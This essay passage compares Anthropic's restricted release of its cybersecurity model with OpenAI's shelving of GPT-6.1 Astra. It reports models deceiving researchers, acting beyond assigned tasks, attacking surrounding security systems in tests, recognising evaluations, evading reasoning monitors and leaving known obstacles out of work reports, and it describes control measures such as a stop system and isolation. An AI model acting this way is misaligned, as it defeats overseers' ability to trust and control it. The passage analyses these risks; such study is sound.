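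In August Anthropic added the restricted model to Claude Security, a tool it had first offered to its business customers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). By October security professionals could apply for one of three tiers of access.

Anthropic says it was paying for defence. It committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and it said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. The list of partners doesn't show which motive mattered more, because the organisations with the most important software also tend to have the most money. The work on open-source projects is better evidence for Anthropic's account, because volunteers who maintain free software are unlikely to become paying customers. Its decision to keep its best model off general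 sale for two months also supports that account. Once Fable 5 was available, the restriction cost Anthropic much less, because it could sell nearly everything except the dangerous functions.

The secrecy about findings also drew criticism. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the original terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Amodei about the limits on disclosure, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Financial regulators had also been pressing for findings to be shared more widely.

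In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with anyone, including journalists, if they followed responsible disclosure. A spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew said that the partners had originally asked for confidentiality. That is plausible, since a bank would not want it known that its software has hundreds of vulnerabilities. But the original terms had taken away the finder's right to go public, which makes the disclosure custom effective.

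Anthropic also gained the attention of officials in Washington. It said in April that it was discussing the model with American officials, and argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Being useful to the government is valuable to Anthropic while the government is trying to stop working with it. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, the Pentagon was using Mythos to repair government systems while hurrying to end its other dealings with the company.

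The attention also had a downside for Anthropic. According to notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations after the US government approved. The heading says that export controls "have been lifted". No company would plan to lose the right to supply its product as part of a sales campaign. The US government also had a say in who could use the model, as the Dutch government had a say in whether Ron Fouchier could send his bird flu paper abroad. Disclosing a software vulnerability normally doesn't require government approval.

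### Why GPT-6.1 Astra was different

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done.

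Vetting customers would not have solved this, because a well-intentioned bank is as exposed as anyone else to an agent that ignores its limits. The custom of vulnerability disclosure does not help either, because there is no outside vendor to warn and OpenAI has to fix the problem itself through further training. Biology's publication rules govern who may read a dangerous result, but here the danger did not come from a reader. Microbial containment is a closer parallel, since it guards against escape as well as misuse.

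OpenAI had already separated these dangers when it described its safeguards for Astra on 1 September. It wrote that a criminal could use a model to do harm or the model could do harm by taking unauthorised actions of its own, and that the second danger exists inside the company as well as after release. The July break-in had shown this. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

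Ordinary product safety explains much of the decision to shelve the update. Customers who give an agent access to their files want it to follow its instructions and report honestly, and a supplier whose agent broke into another company could expect lawsuits. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Ordinary industrial safety also explains the pause in training that OpenAI announced that month, just as a chemical company would shut down a leaking plant. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

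The rival explanation is fear of AI that escapes human control, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did much to popularise. The book warned that a capable system might behave well while people were watching and pursue other aims later. A developer with that fear would worry particularly about deception, check whether a model can tell when it is being tested, and take precautions before its own staff used the model.

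Before widening its internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI examined the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems more thoroughly and built a central system, Control Room, that can stop the models' tasks. OpenAI also rates models on their ability to improve AI systems, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first it released at the High level. Few makers of other products worry that a product will design its successor or recognise when it is being tested. Some Volkswagen cars recognised emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

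Anthropic took a similar precaution earlier. Before giving Mythos to its staff in February, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first review of this kind. Because this check came about five months before the break-in that led to OpenAI's pause, it is better evidence than the pause of a fear that did not depend on a break-in. Anthropic later judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved model but also probably its riskiest, because the model's skill made its rare lapses more dangerous.

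OpenAI's response to its test results looks more like ordinary product judgement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. He concludes that good scores on such tests will mean less and less. Someone who took Bostrom's warning literally would have agreed and delayed the release. OpenAI added safeguards and released the model less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, while it was raising money and just before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

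GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had given a similar fault as one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders would need comparable results for both models to know.

FHI's influence on this is hard to isolate because others had spread the same fear independently. Bostrom's book helps explain why a company would test its product for deception, but it explains much less about how much deception OpenAI was willing to accept.
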